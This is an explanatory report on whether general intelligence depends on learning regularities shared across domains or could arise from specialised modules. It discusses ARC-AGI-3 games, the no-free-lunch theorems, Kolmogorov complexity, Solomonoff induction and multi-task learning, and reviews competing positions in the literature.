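# Why general intelligence might require finding patterns shared across domains, and whether specialised modules could do instead

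## The question, its terms and the argument in outline

*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) uses a working definition of general intelligence as the capacity to become competent in any domain of tasks, given enough time and information. The definition is adapted from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) and François Chollet (2019), and is deliberately neutral about the mechanism, on which researchers disagree. Some think a general intelligence must discover patterns that recur across many kinds of problem and reuse them in problems it has never met. Others think enough specialised parts, suitably joined, would also be generally intelligent, although nobody has shown a general way to join them. Human beings are the only agreed example of general intelligence, so researchers cannot settle the question by comparing cases.

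### An unfamiliar game

The puzzle games described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) are a concrete case. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. No text explains the rules or the goal, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the hidden rules of one game, BP35. Pressing left moves the player's piece one cell if that cell is clear. When gravity points upwards, the piece rises into clear space. Clicking on a green support removes it.

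Liu and colleagues recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they worked through 25 such games. One player of BP35 took an object for a teleport pipe like those in Mario games, then dropped the idea when the game's response showed it was wrong. The episode shows how a general learner would approach the game. It would bring expectations from elsewhere (solid things block movement, unsupported things fall), test them with little effort and keep the ones that hold true. Players made comparisons with something outside the game in 37 of the 144 successful human attempts.

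Suppose instead that a collection of modules holds a chess engine, a route planner, a solver for sliding-block puzzles, and a router that decides which module handles each input. If the sliding-block solver happens to allow for gravity that reverses, the collection may immediately outperform any person. If no module fits the game, the collection must combine its modules in a way nobody planned or make a new one. The dispute is largely about what that step requires.

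Existing AI systems combine elements of both approaches. In March 2026 the best of them scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, while people could solve every game. By October, Liu and colleagues were describing the public games as close to saturated by language models running inside well-designed harnesses (the software around a model). One harness stores past screens for later retrieval, another writes executable models of the game, and a third checks hypotheses against replays. In these systems a single broadly trained network does the reasoning, supported by specialised parts that people designed for this sort of task. Developers can also study the public games in advance, so the result is weaker evidence about unforeseen domains than it looks.

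### Terms

In this report, a domain is a family of problems with its own rules, measure of success and kinds of input, such as chess or protein folding. A regularity is a pattern that lets someone predict data or describe them more briefly than by listing them. For example, one short rule can describe the thousand even numbers from 2 to 2,000.

Two domains share a regularity when a single description accounts for part of both. The ARC Prize Foundation used this idea to test games for novelty. It treated two games as probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of their separate solutions. If each separate solution ran to 200 lines, a joint program of 200 lines would count against the games, but one of 260 lines would be acceptable, even though it saves 140 lines. Games that pass can therefore have a good deal in common. All of them rely on the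 same few assumptions about persistent objects, basic geometry, simple physics and things that pursue goals.

A general learner is one learning procedure that works on many domains, including some its designers did not foresee. A module is a component built or trained for one domain or function, with internal workings largely separate from those of other modules. Transfer is improvement on one task from learning another, and negative transfer is harm to one task from learning another. For example, a tennis player who takes up badminton may benefit from the footwork they learned in tennis but be hindered by the habit of keeping a stiff wrist. These definitions allow a general learner to develop modules of its own, which matters a great deal to the question.

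### Five premises

The case for shared patterns rests on five premises:

1. A general intelligence meets domains that nobody foresaw.
2. A fixed set of modules covers only domains that somebody did foresee.
3. Real domains share regularities.
4. A learner that finds those regularities can learn a new domain more cheaply.
5. Joining modules into one working system itself takes something general.

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a forum essay about AI risk, gives a short version of much of this argument. Any mind is smaller than the world around it and has to work from summaries. This is possible because the world contains "regularities and common patterns everywhere". But nobody knows in advance what the next level of description will look like, whether in biology or in geopolitics, so the mind must be able to model anything. The essay supports its conclusion by analogy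 with Turing-completeness, the property of being able to run any computation, which a system either has or lacks. The analogy is weaker than it seems, because Turing-completeness concerns what a machine could compute with unlimited time and memory, and a machine can have it and learn nothing. It does not bear on the resources needed for learning, which are the subject of the fourth premise.

A general intelligence will face unforeseen domains partly by definition, since "any domain" includes those nobody has thought of. But how often such domains turn up is an empirical question. If the list of domains worth mastering is long but few new ones will be added, an engineer could in principle build a specialised module for each.

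The limit on a fixed set of modules also looks true by definition, but its practical importance depends on how much a fixed set can handle. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* gives the example of a language model that is told the nonsense word "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asked for 3 plus vulpnftj. It answers 2. The word is new to the model, but a fixed equation-solving module with a blank for the variable's name could do the same. The essay conjectures that language models work as a tree of such modules, each with blanks to fill, but it offers no measurements. A hundred modules applied three in a row already give a million possible sequences, but we can't tell from that number whether the sequences reach new domains or only new problems within old ones.

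The argument depends on the empirical claim that real domains share regularities, because the no-free-lunch theorems show that no learner beats any other on average across all possible problems. Structure alone is not enough, because a world can be rich in regularities without its domains having many in common. A commenter on *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, described two families of landscapes in which a searcher looks for the highest point. In one, a broad hill lies under heavy noise. There is little structure to exploit, but a single simple model of the hill is still the best anyone can do. In the other, a hundred tall spikes stand on an almost featureless plain. There is a great deal to exploit, but each spike needs separate treatment.

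Even if domains share regularities, finding them may not be worth the effort. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, compares two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on her own routes, but Beth does better everywhere else. Studying the map is worth the effort only if Beth has enough new places to go, and how many is enough will differ from one learner to another. Researchers can measure the effort of learning in examples, computing time or, as in ARC-AGI-3, actions.

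The claim about joining modules is a conjecture about engineering, and the least certain of the five. It has some intuitive appeal. To send BP35 to the right module, a router must recognise what sort of problem an unlabelled game is, which seems to require some understanding of every domain. But a crude rule might be enough, such as trying each module for a while and keeping the one that scores best. That works when scores arrive quickly. In BP35 nobody states the goal, so a router may use many actions before it has any scores to compare.

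### "More with less"

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) makes the strongest recent case for shared patterns. It begins with coarse-graining, which means describing something without most of its detail while still predicting what it will do. Fluid dynamics, for example, describes water by bulk properties such as mass and pressure and ignores the individual molecules. Krakauer and colleagues reserve the term "emergent intelligence" for using such descriptions internally on a broad range of problems. They add that people often link these descriptions by analogy, so a small modification lets them apply an idea much more widely.

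The inverse-square law is an example of a pattern shared across domains. Whatever spreads evenly from a point in three dimensions covers a sphere of area 4πr², so its strength at distance r is proportional to 1/r². The force between two masses is F = Gm₁m₂/r², and the force between two charges is F = kq₁q₂/r². The intensity of sound from a small source in open air is I = P/(4πr²), where P is the power of the source. A physicist who understands one of these laws only needs to learn what acts as the source and what the constant is to understand the next. The third and fourth premises are both true here, since the domains share a regularity and knowing it leaves less to learn.

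A calculator contains many efficient procedures, such as the Taylor expansion and Stirling's formula, but nobody calls it intelligent. It cannot draw analogies between its procedures or modify one into a new ability. Krakauer and colleagues write that a gifted mathematician is "clearly not just a vast assemblage of diverse calculators", and typically has rather poor calculators to work with. The mathematician can do "more with less", explaining a growing number of phenomena with a modest set of ideas, whereas an assemblage does "more with more", adding a new piece for each new thing. In September 2025, they judged that language models had shown emergent capability at best, and that the models' intelligence in this sense remained unproven.

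They also draw on an experiment in which monkeys and people learned two sets of pairings between arbitrary symbols, each set forming a context. Through trial and error, both developed a pattern of activity in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, that let them infer which context applied. People could develop the same pattern within minutes when somebody explained the task in words. This is good evidence that a compact description can replace a lot of practice, but weaker evidence about transfer between domains, because the instruction was about the same task.

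Part of the case depends on how intelligence is defined. If intelligence means economy, ten million modules that outperformed people at everything would still not qualify, even though they would serve anyone who wanted only the performance. Krakauer and colleagues grant that any elegant algorithm has a brute-force alternative that also works. Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, adds that most human expertise would fail their test too. Their argument is therefore more useful as a claim about resources. It gives a reason to expect that a learner without shared patterns will need far more data, energy and machinery, but it leaves open whether someone could provide them.

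### Three positions and their predictions

The choice between a general learner and a set of modules needs to be stated more precisely. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* treats general intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains, where an optimiser is any process that searches for good solutions. Its compact hypothesis is that some single process, not built from narrow optimisers, works well across real-world domains. Its ensemble hypothesis is that any such process is either hopelessly inefficient or not truly universal, and that competence across domains comes from combining many narrow optimisers. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes something close to the ensemble approach, in which coordinated specialist modules provide the breadth of general intelligence.

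Without the word "efficient", the compact hypothesis would be trivially true, because random search eventually finds the answer to any finite problem. A short definition also does not make an agent compact. AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs up every computable model of its surroundings, can be defined in a few lines of mathematics, but the essay does not count it as compact.

The first commenter objected that the essay had considered only a single process for everything and a fixed set of specialised ones, leaving out agents that need special-purpose processes but can generate them as new tasks arrive. The commenter suspected that the real world favours such agents, because it runs on simple principles that historical accident has made show up differently in different places. The best tool might therefore be "a general way of learning domain-specific optimisers". The essayist replied that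 the ensemble hypothesis had mostly meant this, and that a fixed ensemble seemed impractical because there are too many possible problems.

Deep Blue played only chess. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that a variant of the algorithm behind the Go program AlphaGo went on to break records in chess, and that the same approach also did well at Atari games. The learning procedure was general, but engineers trained a new network for each game, so each network was a specialist, and the one trained for chess could not play Go.

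The three positions differ most usefully in what they predict about transfer.

| Position | A gain in one domain | The next new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Compact general intelligence | Carries over to many others, including some already learned | Cheaper, because the same process applies |
| Fixed ensemble of narrow optimisers | Stays inside its module | No cheaper, and out of reach if no module comes close |
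| General procedure that learns specialised modules | Stays inside its module, unless the procedure itself has improved | Quicker to learn once the procedure has improved |

Failure to transfer from chess to Go does not refute the compact hypothesis, since anyone who gets good at chess learns a lot about particular arrangements of pieces, and that knowledge is useless elsewhere however the learner works internally. A fair test has to separate how well a system does in a second domain before any practice there from how much practice it then needs to reach a given level. The essayist made a similar distinction in answering the comment, saying that improving the procedure that makes modules mostly speeds up learning in new domains and does little for accuracy in old ones.

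The predictions also bear on how fast AI might advance. The essay argues that on the compact hypothesis, one improvement helps in every domain and progress could be rapid, whereas an ensemble has to improve one domain at a time. Another commenter asked why an AI that can run many copies in parallel should not just learn all the domains. The answer depends on how many domains there are and how much work each takes to learn, and the essay gives no figures that would settle this.

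The middle position also changes the argument, because a procedure that makes modules for unforeseen domains is itself a general learner by the definitions above. The second premise therefore counts only against a fixed set of modules, which neither the essayist nor the first commenter defended. The remaining dispute is whether only the system's way of learning is general, or whether its knowledge also contains patterns that apply in several domains, as the inverse-square law does.

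### Breadth and level

Arguments about general intelligence often confuse how many things a system can do with how well it does them. In this report, generality means the range of domains a system can handle, and capability means the level it reaches in them. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires both for artificial general intelligence, calling them versatility and proficiency. Generality comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Morris and colleagues sorted systems into narrow and general in 2023, and that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel responded in 2025 with a five-level scale.

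Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) define generality formally in *On the Measure of a Model*. Let Q be a probability distribution over tasks and f(t) a system's performance on task t, between 0 and 1. Generality is the expected value of f(t) for t drawn from Q. The definition needs no fixed list of benchmark tasks and no hidden quantity called intelligence. They illustrate it with engineers who build sporting robots. One engineer prepares a robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. Another prepares a robot for all three, and it succeeds. But polo was in the second engineer's task distribution from the start, so the example does not address the first premise, which is about a game that no engineer had thought of.

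An average score also doesn't separate how many domains a system can handle from how well it performs in them. Across ten equally likely domains, a system that scores 1 in five and 0 in the rest has the same average, 0.5, as a system that scores 0.5 in all ten. To address this problem, Dhar and colleagues plot success against task difficulty. They measure how widely a system's successes scatter along the difficulty axis and define generality as the reciprocal of that spread. On this account, a general system solves nearly everything up to some difficulty, and then its success rate drops sharply.

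The idea is sound, but the published formula still ties generality to capability. It gives a generality of about 3.5 for a system that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond, but only about 1.2 for a system that solves every task up to difficulty 2 and none beyond. The system that solves more is therefore rated as less general. One way to avoid this is to define capability as the area under the curve, and spread as the departure from a clean step of the same area. Both systems then have no spread and differ only in capability.

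*If Anyone Builds It* concedes that no mature formal theory of generality exists, and suggests a different test, which is how much a system learns rather than how much it knows. The choice of test affects how the rival views compare, because a very large collection of finished modules could perform well in every domain on a long list and still be unable to learn one more. Such a system would be broad by the count of domains but narrow by the test of learning.

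## Why one learner can succeed in many domains

A system that keeps learning new domains needs some basis for predicting things it has not yet seen. The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out any basis that works everywhere, and people who doubt that AI can be general often cite them. In 1996, David Wolpert published the best-known version for supervised learning, in which a learner sees correctly labelled examples and then has to label new ones. He proved that, on average over all possible problems, every learner is equally accurate on the examples it has not seen.

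### Eight inputs, three of them unlabelled

Suppose there are eight possible inputs, numbered 0 to 7, each with a label of 0 or 1. The labels of inputs 0 to 4 are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and a learner has to predict the other three. Those three labels have 2³ = 8 possible combinations. One learner continues the alternating pattern and predicts 1, 0, 1. Another reverses the pattern and predicts 0, 1, 0. A third predicts 0 every time. The table shows how many labels each learner predicts correctly.

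| True labels of inputs 5, 6, 7 | Continues the pattern | Reverses the pattern | Always predicts 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Of the eight cases, each learner gets all three labels right in one, two right in three, one right in three and none right in one. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2022) gives an example with the same spread of results. A more sophisticated learner would do no better, because any label it predicts for input 5 is correct in exactly four of the eight cases.

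Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove the general result with a similar counting argument in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. With n inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already labelled, k^(n−m) functions fit the data. Exactly k^(n−m−1) of them assign a given label to a given unseen input, so the data favour no label over another.

### What the theorem assumes

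The average counts only unseen inputs, since any learner could memorise the others. It also treats all eight combinations of the three unknown labels as equally likely, so the five known labels give no information about them. This is a strong assumption. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that anyone who accepted it would have to think 0 and 1 equally likely to come next, even after a million 1s.

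If some combinations are likelier than others, learners' averages can differ. Suppose the labels keep alternating half of the time, and the other seven combinations share the remaining probability equally. The learner that continues the pattern now averages 2.14 correct labels, and the one that reverses it averages 0.86. But if 0, 1, 0 is the combination that occurs half of the time, the two averages swap, even though the distribution is just as far from uniform.

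Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, makes the same point in general terms. He uses the uniform distribution as a mathematical tool and does not claim that real problems follow it. But he warns that showing that they don't is not by itself a reason to choose one learner over another. That choice also requires showing that the learner's inductive bias fits the problems it will meet.

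Even ordinary scientific practice depends on such a fit. Researchers often choose between methods by cross-validation, which means holding back some of the data and picking the method that predicts it best. Wolpert compares this with "anti-cross-validation", which picks the method that predicts it worst. Over all possible problems, anti-cross-validation's wins and losses against cross-validation balance out when weighted by size. Nobody would use it, so scientists evidently assume something about the world, but Wolpert notes that no one has managed to state the assumption formally.

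Another version of the theorem needs no assumption about which problems are likely. For every learner, there is some task on which it will probably do badly while a different learner does perfectly. Goldblum and colleagues point out that this matters in practice only if the learner encounters such a task. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) adds that the worst case also depends on inputs being spread evenly over a large space. If a million inputs are possible but only a thousand ever occur, all equally likely, a learner needs closer to a thousand examples than a million.

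### Compressible strings are rare

To find out whether real problems are the kind a single learner could handle, researchers need a measure of structure that applies in any domain. They usually use Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs an object x in some fixed programming language. A very short program can output a million alternating 0s and 1s, but the shortest program that outputs the results of a million coin flips is almost certainly not much shorter than the list of results.

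Few strings are compressible, because there are few short programs. Fewer than 2^(n−k+1) programs have n − k bits or less, whereas there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. If every string is equally likely, then

P(K(x) ≤ n − k) ≤ 2^(n−k+1) / 2ⁿ = 2^(1−k).

For k = 20 the limit is 2^(−19), or 1 in 524,288, so at most about two strings in a million have a program at least 20 bits shorter than they are, however long the strings are. The uniform average in Wolpert's theorem is therefore almost entirely over problems with no pattern to learn.

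Real data are far more compressible than uniformly random data. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a large set of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes with a standard program. When they randomly shuffled the data first, the result was 837 megabytes. A collection of recorded speech compressed to 8.4 gigabytes, against 9.7 after shuffling. The probability that uniformly random data would compress as well as either of the originals is less than 1 in 10 to the power of a billion. The compressed sizes are only upper limits on the data's complexity, because no program can determine in general whether a shorter description exists.

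### Solomonoff's universal learner

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of this theory of complexity, proposed a learner that favours short descriptions in every domain. Its prior is based on a computer that can run any program and is given random coin flips as its program. The prior for a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the computer's output begins with x. Any particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L), so a 30-bit program counts for 1,024 times as much as a 40-bit one. After seeing x, the learner assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to the next bit being 1, where x1 is x followed by a 1.

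The same prior is also a weighted average of all the predictors that programs can specify. If we measure loss in bits, a predictor loses one bit when it gives a probability of 1/2 to what happens and two bits when it gives 1/4. If a specialised predictor has weight 2^(−1,000) in the average, the average loses at most 1,000 bits more than that predictor in total, however long the sequence. Given enough data, a single learner can therefore predict almost as well as any computable specialist. This also blurs the contrast between general learners and collections of modules, because the ideal general learner is a collection of all possible specialists, with a rule that moves weight towards those that predict well.

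No computer can run this learner, because calculating M(x) exactly would require knowing which programs eventually print x, and there is no general way to tell whether a program will run for ever. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) uses an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 to show that any learner a computer can run must fail on some computable patterns. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by repeatedly running the predictor on the bits so far and adding a bit to which it gives a probability of 1/2 or less. The sequence follows a computable rule, because the predictor is computable. But the predictor never learns the sequence, because it never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2.

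Supporters treat Solomonoff's learner as an ideal that real ones can approximate. Sterkenburg doubts that this gives much guidance, partly because complexity depends on the programming language. Changing the language adds at most the length of a translator, a fixed number of bits that hardly matters for very long strings. But for any given string, the right choice of languages can make the difference arbitrarily large. With a suitable language and limit on computing time, any learner would count as an approximation.

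Ebtekar and colleagues accept that no language is neutral, and propose measuring complexity relative to the information a learner already has. For example, someone with a copy of *Hamlet* can specify its text in a few words, while someone without one has to write it all out. They prove that a predictor can do substantially better than Solomonoff's learner with the same information only if the predictor's code already contains extra information about the data. No short program can create such information. This approach handles the choice of language better than declaring one language natural, but it still assumes unlimited computing time, which is the resource real learners have least of.

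### Simple data and simple networks

Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data tend to be simple, that neural networks are biased towards simple functions, and that this is why one kind of network can work in so many domains. They begin by restating the no-free-lunch theorem in terms of compression. A classifier that predicts labels well can be used to store them in fewer bits. If it gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, a standard coding method uses about 0.15 bits per label. Storing 100,000 yes-or-no labels then takes about 15,200 bits plus the length of the classifier, instead of 100,000 bits.

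Random labels almost never have a short description, so no short classifier can predict them. If n labels come at random from C classes, then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier p satisfies

CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n)(K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c).

Here CE(p) is the average of −ln of the probability that p gives to the correct label, and c is a small constant. With 100,000 yes-or-no labels, δ = 0.01 and a classifier of 1,000 bits, the limit is about 0.686 if c is negligible, compared with 0.693 for pure guessing. Unlike Wolpert's theorem, this version shows explicitly that learning fails because the data are incompressible, and it does not rule out success on compressible data.

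Goldblum and colleagues trained small convolutional networks, which are designed for images, on tables about subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays. They turned each row into a picture, with one pixel for each feature, and trained the networks to classify the pictures. Convolutional networks suit local patterns that can appear anywhere in an image, so they are a poor match for tables. They still performed well, and an upper limit on their error, calculated from their compressed size, was close to their error on new rows.

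This is good evidence that a single design can learn unrelated domains. But each table had its own newly trained network, as each game did with the descendants of AlphaGo, so nothing learned from one table could help with another. The compressed size was also small partly because Goldblum and colleagues restricted training to between 250 and 2,000 adjustable numbers and then rounded them. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training can find simple, accurate solutions than that ordinary training favours them.

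Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether untrained language models favour simplicity. They gave GPT-2, a model from 2019, random parameters and had it generate 100,000 binary strings, each 100 symbols long. They measured a string's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. Uniformly random strings had an average complexity of 98.36, and strings from the untrained models averaged about 98.00. The difference is statistically clear but tiny. After training, strings from the smallest GPT-2 averaged 60.81 and those from the largest averaged 46.34.

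Averages over long strings can hide a strong bias towards a few very simple ones. In a separate test with ten-symbol strings, the untrained models did produce repetitive strings much more often than complex ones. But training on text produced the great majority of the bias in the longer strings, and a bias learned this way may not suit domains that have little in common with anything people write about.

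In tests now mainly of historical interest, researchers gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, number sequences generated from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell roughly exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it. Larger versions gave simple sequences higher probabilities than much smaller ones did. All the versions had already been trained on huge amounts of text, so the tests cannot show whether the bias towards simple sequences came from the models' design or from that text.

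More recent work has tried to find where the bias comes from. Sterkenburg describes a 2025 study in which Mingard and colleagues chose the parameters of small networks at random and recorded which true-or-false functions resulted. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^(−K̃), where K̃ is an estimate of its complexity from a common compression algorithm. Sterkenburg considers this a useful finding about one particular bias, and objects only to treating that bias as a version of Solomonoff's universal one. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Jacot that relates a measure of the size of a network's parameters, under certain assumptions, to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. It is not yet clear whether practical training keeps the parameters small by this measure. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether networks favour short programs in general.

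### How many examples a simple rule needs

A preference for simple rules also limits how badly a learner can be misled by its training examples. Goldblum and colleagues use the bound

R ≤ R̂ + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. R is the rate of error on new examples, R̂ is the rate on the training examples, and n is the number of training examples. K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the learned rule, in a form of code that marks its own end. The bound works because a rule can fit the training examples by luck, and the danger grows with the number of rules the learner might have picked. Since there are few short rules, a short one that fits well is unlikely to be a fluke.

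If K = 1,000 bits, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, then K ln 2 is about 693 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.6, so the fraction is 697.7/200,000 = 0.0035 and its square root is about 0.06. With 99% confidence, a rule that is wrong on 10% of the training examples will be wrong on at most about 16% of new ones. If the rule took 100,000 bits to write down, the bound would allow a gap of 0.59, so it could not guarantee better than guessing on a yes-or-no question.

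No term in the formula refers to the domain, so the same calculation applies to X-rays and to chess positions. But the bound controls only the gap between the two error rates. It does not imply that R̂ is low, which happens only if a short rule fits the domain. Ebtekar and colleagues explain that theory can guarantee either that a learner does not mistake noise for a pattern or that it does not miss a pattern, but cannot guarantee both without an assumption about the problem. The bound also assumes that the new examples come from the same source as the old ones, so it covers new cases from the same domain but not from an unfamiliar one.

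A short rule may also be impossible to find in practice. A good pseudo-random number generator is a short program, so its output has low Kolmogorov complexity, but it is designed so that nobody can predict the next number in a reasonable time. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in transformers, the networks behind most language models. A standard transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each input, so it cannot carry out many simple procedures that take a long time to run.

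The same mathematics supports automatic choice among specialists. Suppose a system can choose from 100 million finished models and has 20,000 labelled examples that none of them trained on. With an equal prior for each model, the bound implies with 99% confidence that the chosen model's error on new examples will exceed its error on those 20,000 by at most about 2.4 percentage points. Goldblum and colleagues give a looser figure of 3.4. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, although running them all would be impractical. Choosing a module therefore requires labelled examples, but surprisingly few, and this supports the modular proposal as much as it supports a general learner.

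Goldblum and colleagues combined two image classifiers, GoogLeNet, which did better on small datasets, and a vision transformer, which did better on a large one. They mixed the two outputs using a single learned number, with a penalty for relying on the transformer. The combination scored 93.9% on the small dataset CIFAR-10, compared with 93.8% for GoogLeNet alone, and 81.1% on the large dataset ImageNet, the same as the transformer alone. On CIFAR-100, another small dataset, it scored 72.0%, three points below GoogLeNet. They present this as a single learner that suits data of any size, but it could equally count as two modules with a very simple router, and all three tests involved classifying images.

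### Whether the theorem counts against generality

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should give up generality as a goal, and that an AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry. They use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that general AI is infeasible if it must cover every computable task, because no learner is best at every problem. They add that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will outperform it.

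The theorem does not support this conclusion, because it gives specialists no advantage either. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), a survey of the field, plots how well different classifiers, including a general-purpose one, do across all possible distributions, and the area under every curve is the same. A protein-folding program also does no better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. To rank it above a general learner, someone has to say which problems matter, and the ranking then depends on whether those problems have enough in common for one inductive bias to suit them all. The forum essay *Is There a Sound Argument for Generality in AI?* makes a similar mistake. It infers that a general model must have drawbacks in some areas, which is true, but those areas could consist entirely of patternless problems that nobody wants to solve.

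The theorem doesn't directly apply to Legg and Hutter's "universal intelligence", the definition that Goldfeder and colleagues criticise most on this ground. That measure covers all computable environments but weights each one by 2^(−K), so simple environments count for much more than complex ones and the average is far from uniform.

A stronger argument is that no finite system has the resources to master infinitely many unrelated tasks. But dividing a budget among tasks assumes that effort spent on one doesn't help with the others. Suppose each of ten domains takes 1,000 hours to learn separately, and 900 of those hours are spent learning a pattern that all ten share. Learning them together then takes 900 + 10 × 100 = 1,900 hours instead of 10,000. If the domains share nothing, learning them together saves no time and may even make performance worse (negative transfer). The resource limit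 also applies to modules, since a finite budget can support only a finite number of them. A general learner can get around this limit by learning each task only when it comes up.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, responded to LeCun's view in a post on X in December 2025. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, he said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and argued that the human brain is general because, like a Turing machine, it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and data, and can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". They say people feel general because they cannot see their own blind spots.

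Hassabis is right that a system can be general without being universal, and this distinction defeats the argument from the theorem. His comparison with Turing machines is less useful because, like the earlier analogy with Turing-completeness, it leaves out the resources that learning requires. But the reply about slivers is also flawed, because it counts possible functions as if they all mattered equally, and nearly all of them are incompressible. Every learner can represent only a tiny fraction of possible functions, so that fraction does not measure how well people cope with the problems that actually arise.

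Chess is their better evidence. The game has simple rules, and ordinary computers play it much better than Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest human player. This shows that human capability can be low even in a highly structured domain, but it isn't much evidence against human generality, because people can learn chess and a vast number of other things to some degree.

The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests. Goldfeder and colleagues want AI to adapt quickly to any task people can do, and to useful tasks people cannot do, and they would measure progress by how fast it learns. They also recommend training that gives a system "generic knowledge" before it specialises. Their proposal is very close to a general procedure that learns specialised modules. Their distinctive prediction is that a system trained on both proteins and laundry will not match a specialist such as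 AlphaFold unless it develops specialised internal parts. The theorem cannot establish whether this prediction is true.

### Simple domains need not be alike

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that real-world datasets "share structure to a large extent". This could mean that the datasets are all simple, or that the same regularities occur in them. Their experiments support the first reading, which does not imply the second. For example, the digits of π and the rules of chess both have short descriptions, so a learner biased towards short descriptions is well placed to learn either, but learning one does not help with learning the other.

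Suppose two domains each have a complexity of 1,000 bits. If they follow the same rule, a program of little more than 1,000 bits describes both. If they have nothing in common, the shortest joint program takes about 2,000 bits. Simple domains can have everything, something or nothing in common, but their simplicity limits how much information they can share. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the information one object gives about another cannot exceed the complexity of either, apart from a small constant, so two very simple domains can share very little.

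To measure how much structure two datasets share, researchers would have to compress them together and compare the result with the sum of their separate compressed sizes, much as the ARC Prize Foundation did when it tested its games for novelty. Goldblum and colleagues only compressed each dataset separately. Their sample may also make the claim about simplicity look stronger than it is, since datasets become standard in machine learning partly because machines can learn them. They acknowledge that they cannot be sure their observations hold for every dataset.

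Ebtekar and colleagues show that the no-free-lunch theorem also applies when a learner infers that an unforeseen domain will be simple because earlier ones were. If a new problem has eight inputs, each with one of two labels, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them. However many earlier problems followed simple rules, all 256 remain logically possible, and a learner that began with no bias would have no reason to prefer any of them.

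Evolution could not have supplied the missing bias from nothing. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an enormous population of creatures, each born with a random rule for responding to inputs. Every possible rule is equally common, and creatures that give a wrong response die. After three days the survivors have passed three tests, but on the fourth day they do no better than chance. Selection works only if some rules were more common to begin with, as they would be if simple molecular machinery formed more easily than complex machinery. A general learner and a designer of modules therefore both have to assume that new problems will resemble old ones in some way.

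The bound on error shows how many fewer examples a learner could need if domains share regularities. The rule of 1,000 bits needed 100,000 examples for a gap of 0.06. If 600 of those bits describe a regularity the learner already knows from another domain, only 400 bits are new, and about 40,000 examples are enough for the same gap. If the two domains have nothing in common, the learner needs the full 100,000, even if both domains are simple.

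## How learning one domain helps with another

To reuse a pattern in a new domain, a learner must first extract it from earlier domains, without knowing which of the things it learns there will be useful later. The standard method is to train one network on many tasks, with most of the network shared across tasks.

### A shared part and many small ones

Jonathan Baxter worked out the mathematics of this method in the 1990s. *Learning Model Bias*, an early paper of his that went online in 2019, describes a network in which a shared part turns every input into an internal description. Each task has its own small output part, which turns that description into an answer. When the network makes a mistake on one task, training adjusts only the shared part and that task's output part. Every example of every task therefore helps to train the shared part.

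Baxter's main example is handwriting. People write letters at different angles and sizes, so a shared part of the network that straightens and rescales each letter helps it recognise an A as much as a B. A network trained only to recognise As may never learn this general step, because features specific to that letter may be enough.

A rough count shows how much sharing can save. Suppose a network needs about one example for each number that training has to set. If the shared part has b numbers and each of the n output parts has a, there are b + na numbers in all. If every task supplies the same number of examples, each must supply

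(b + na) / n = a + b/n.

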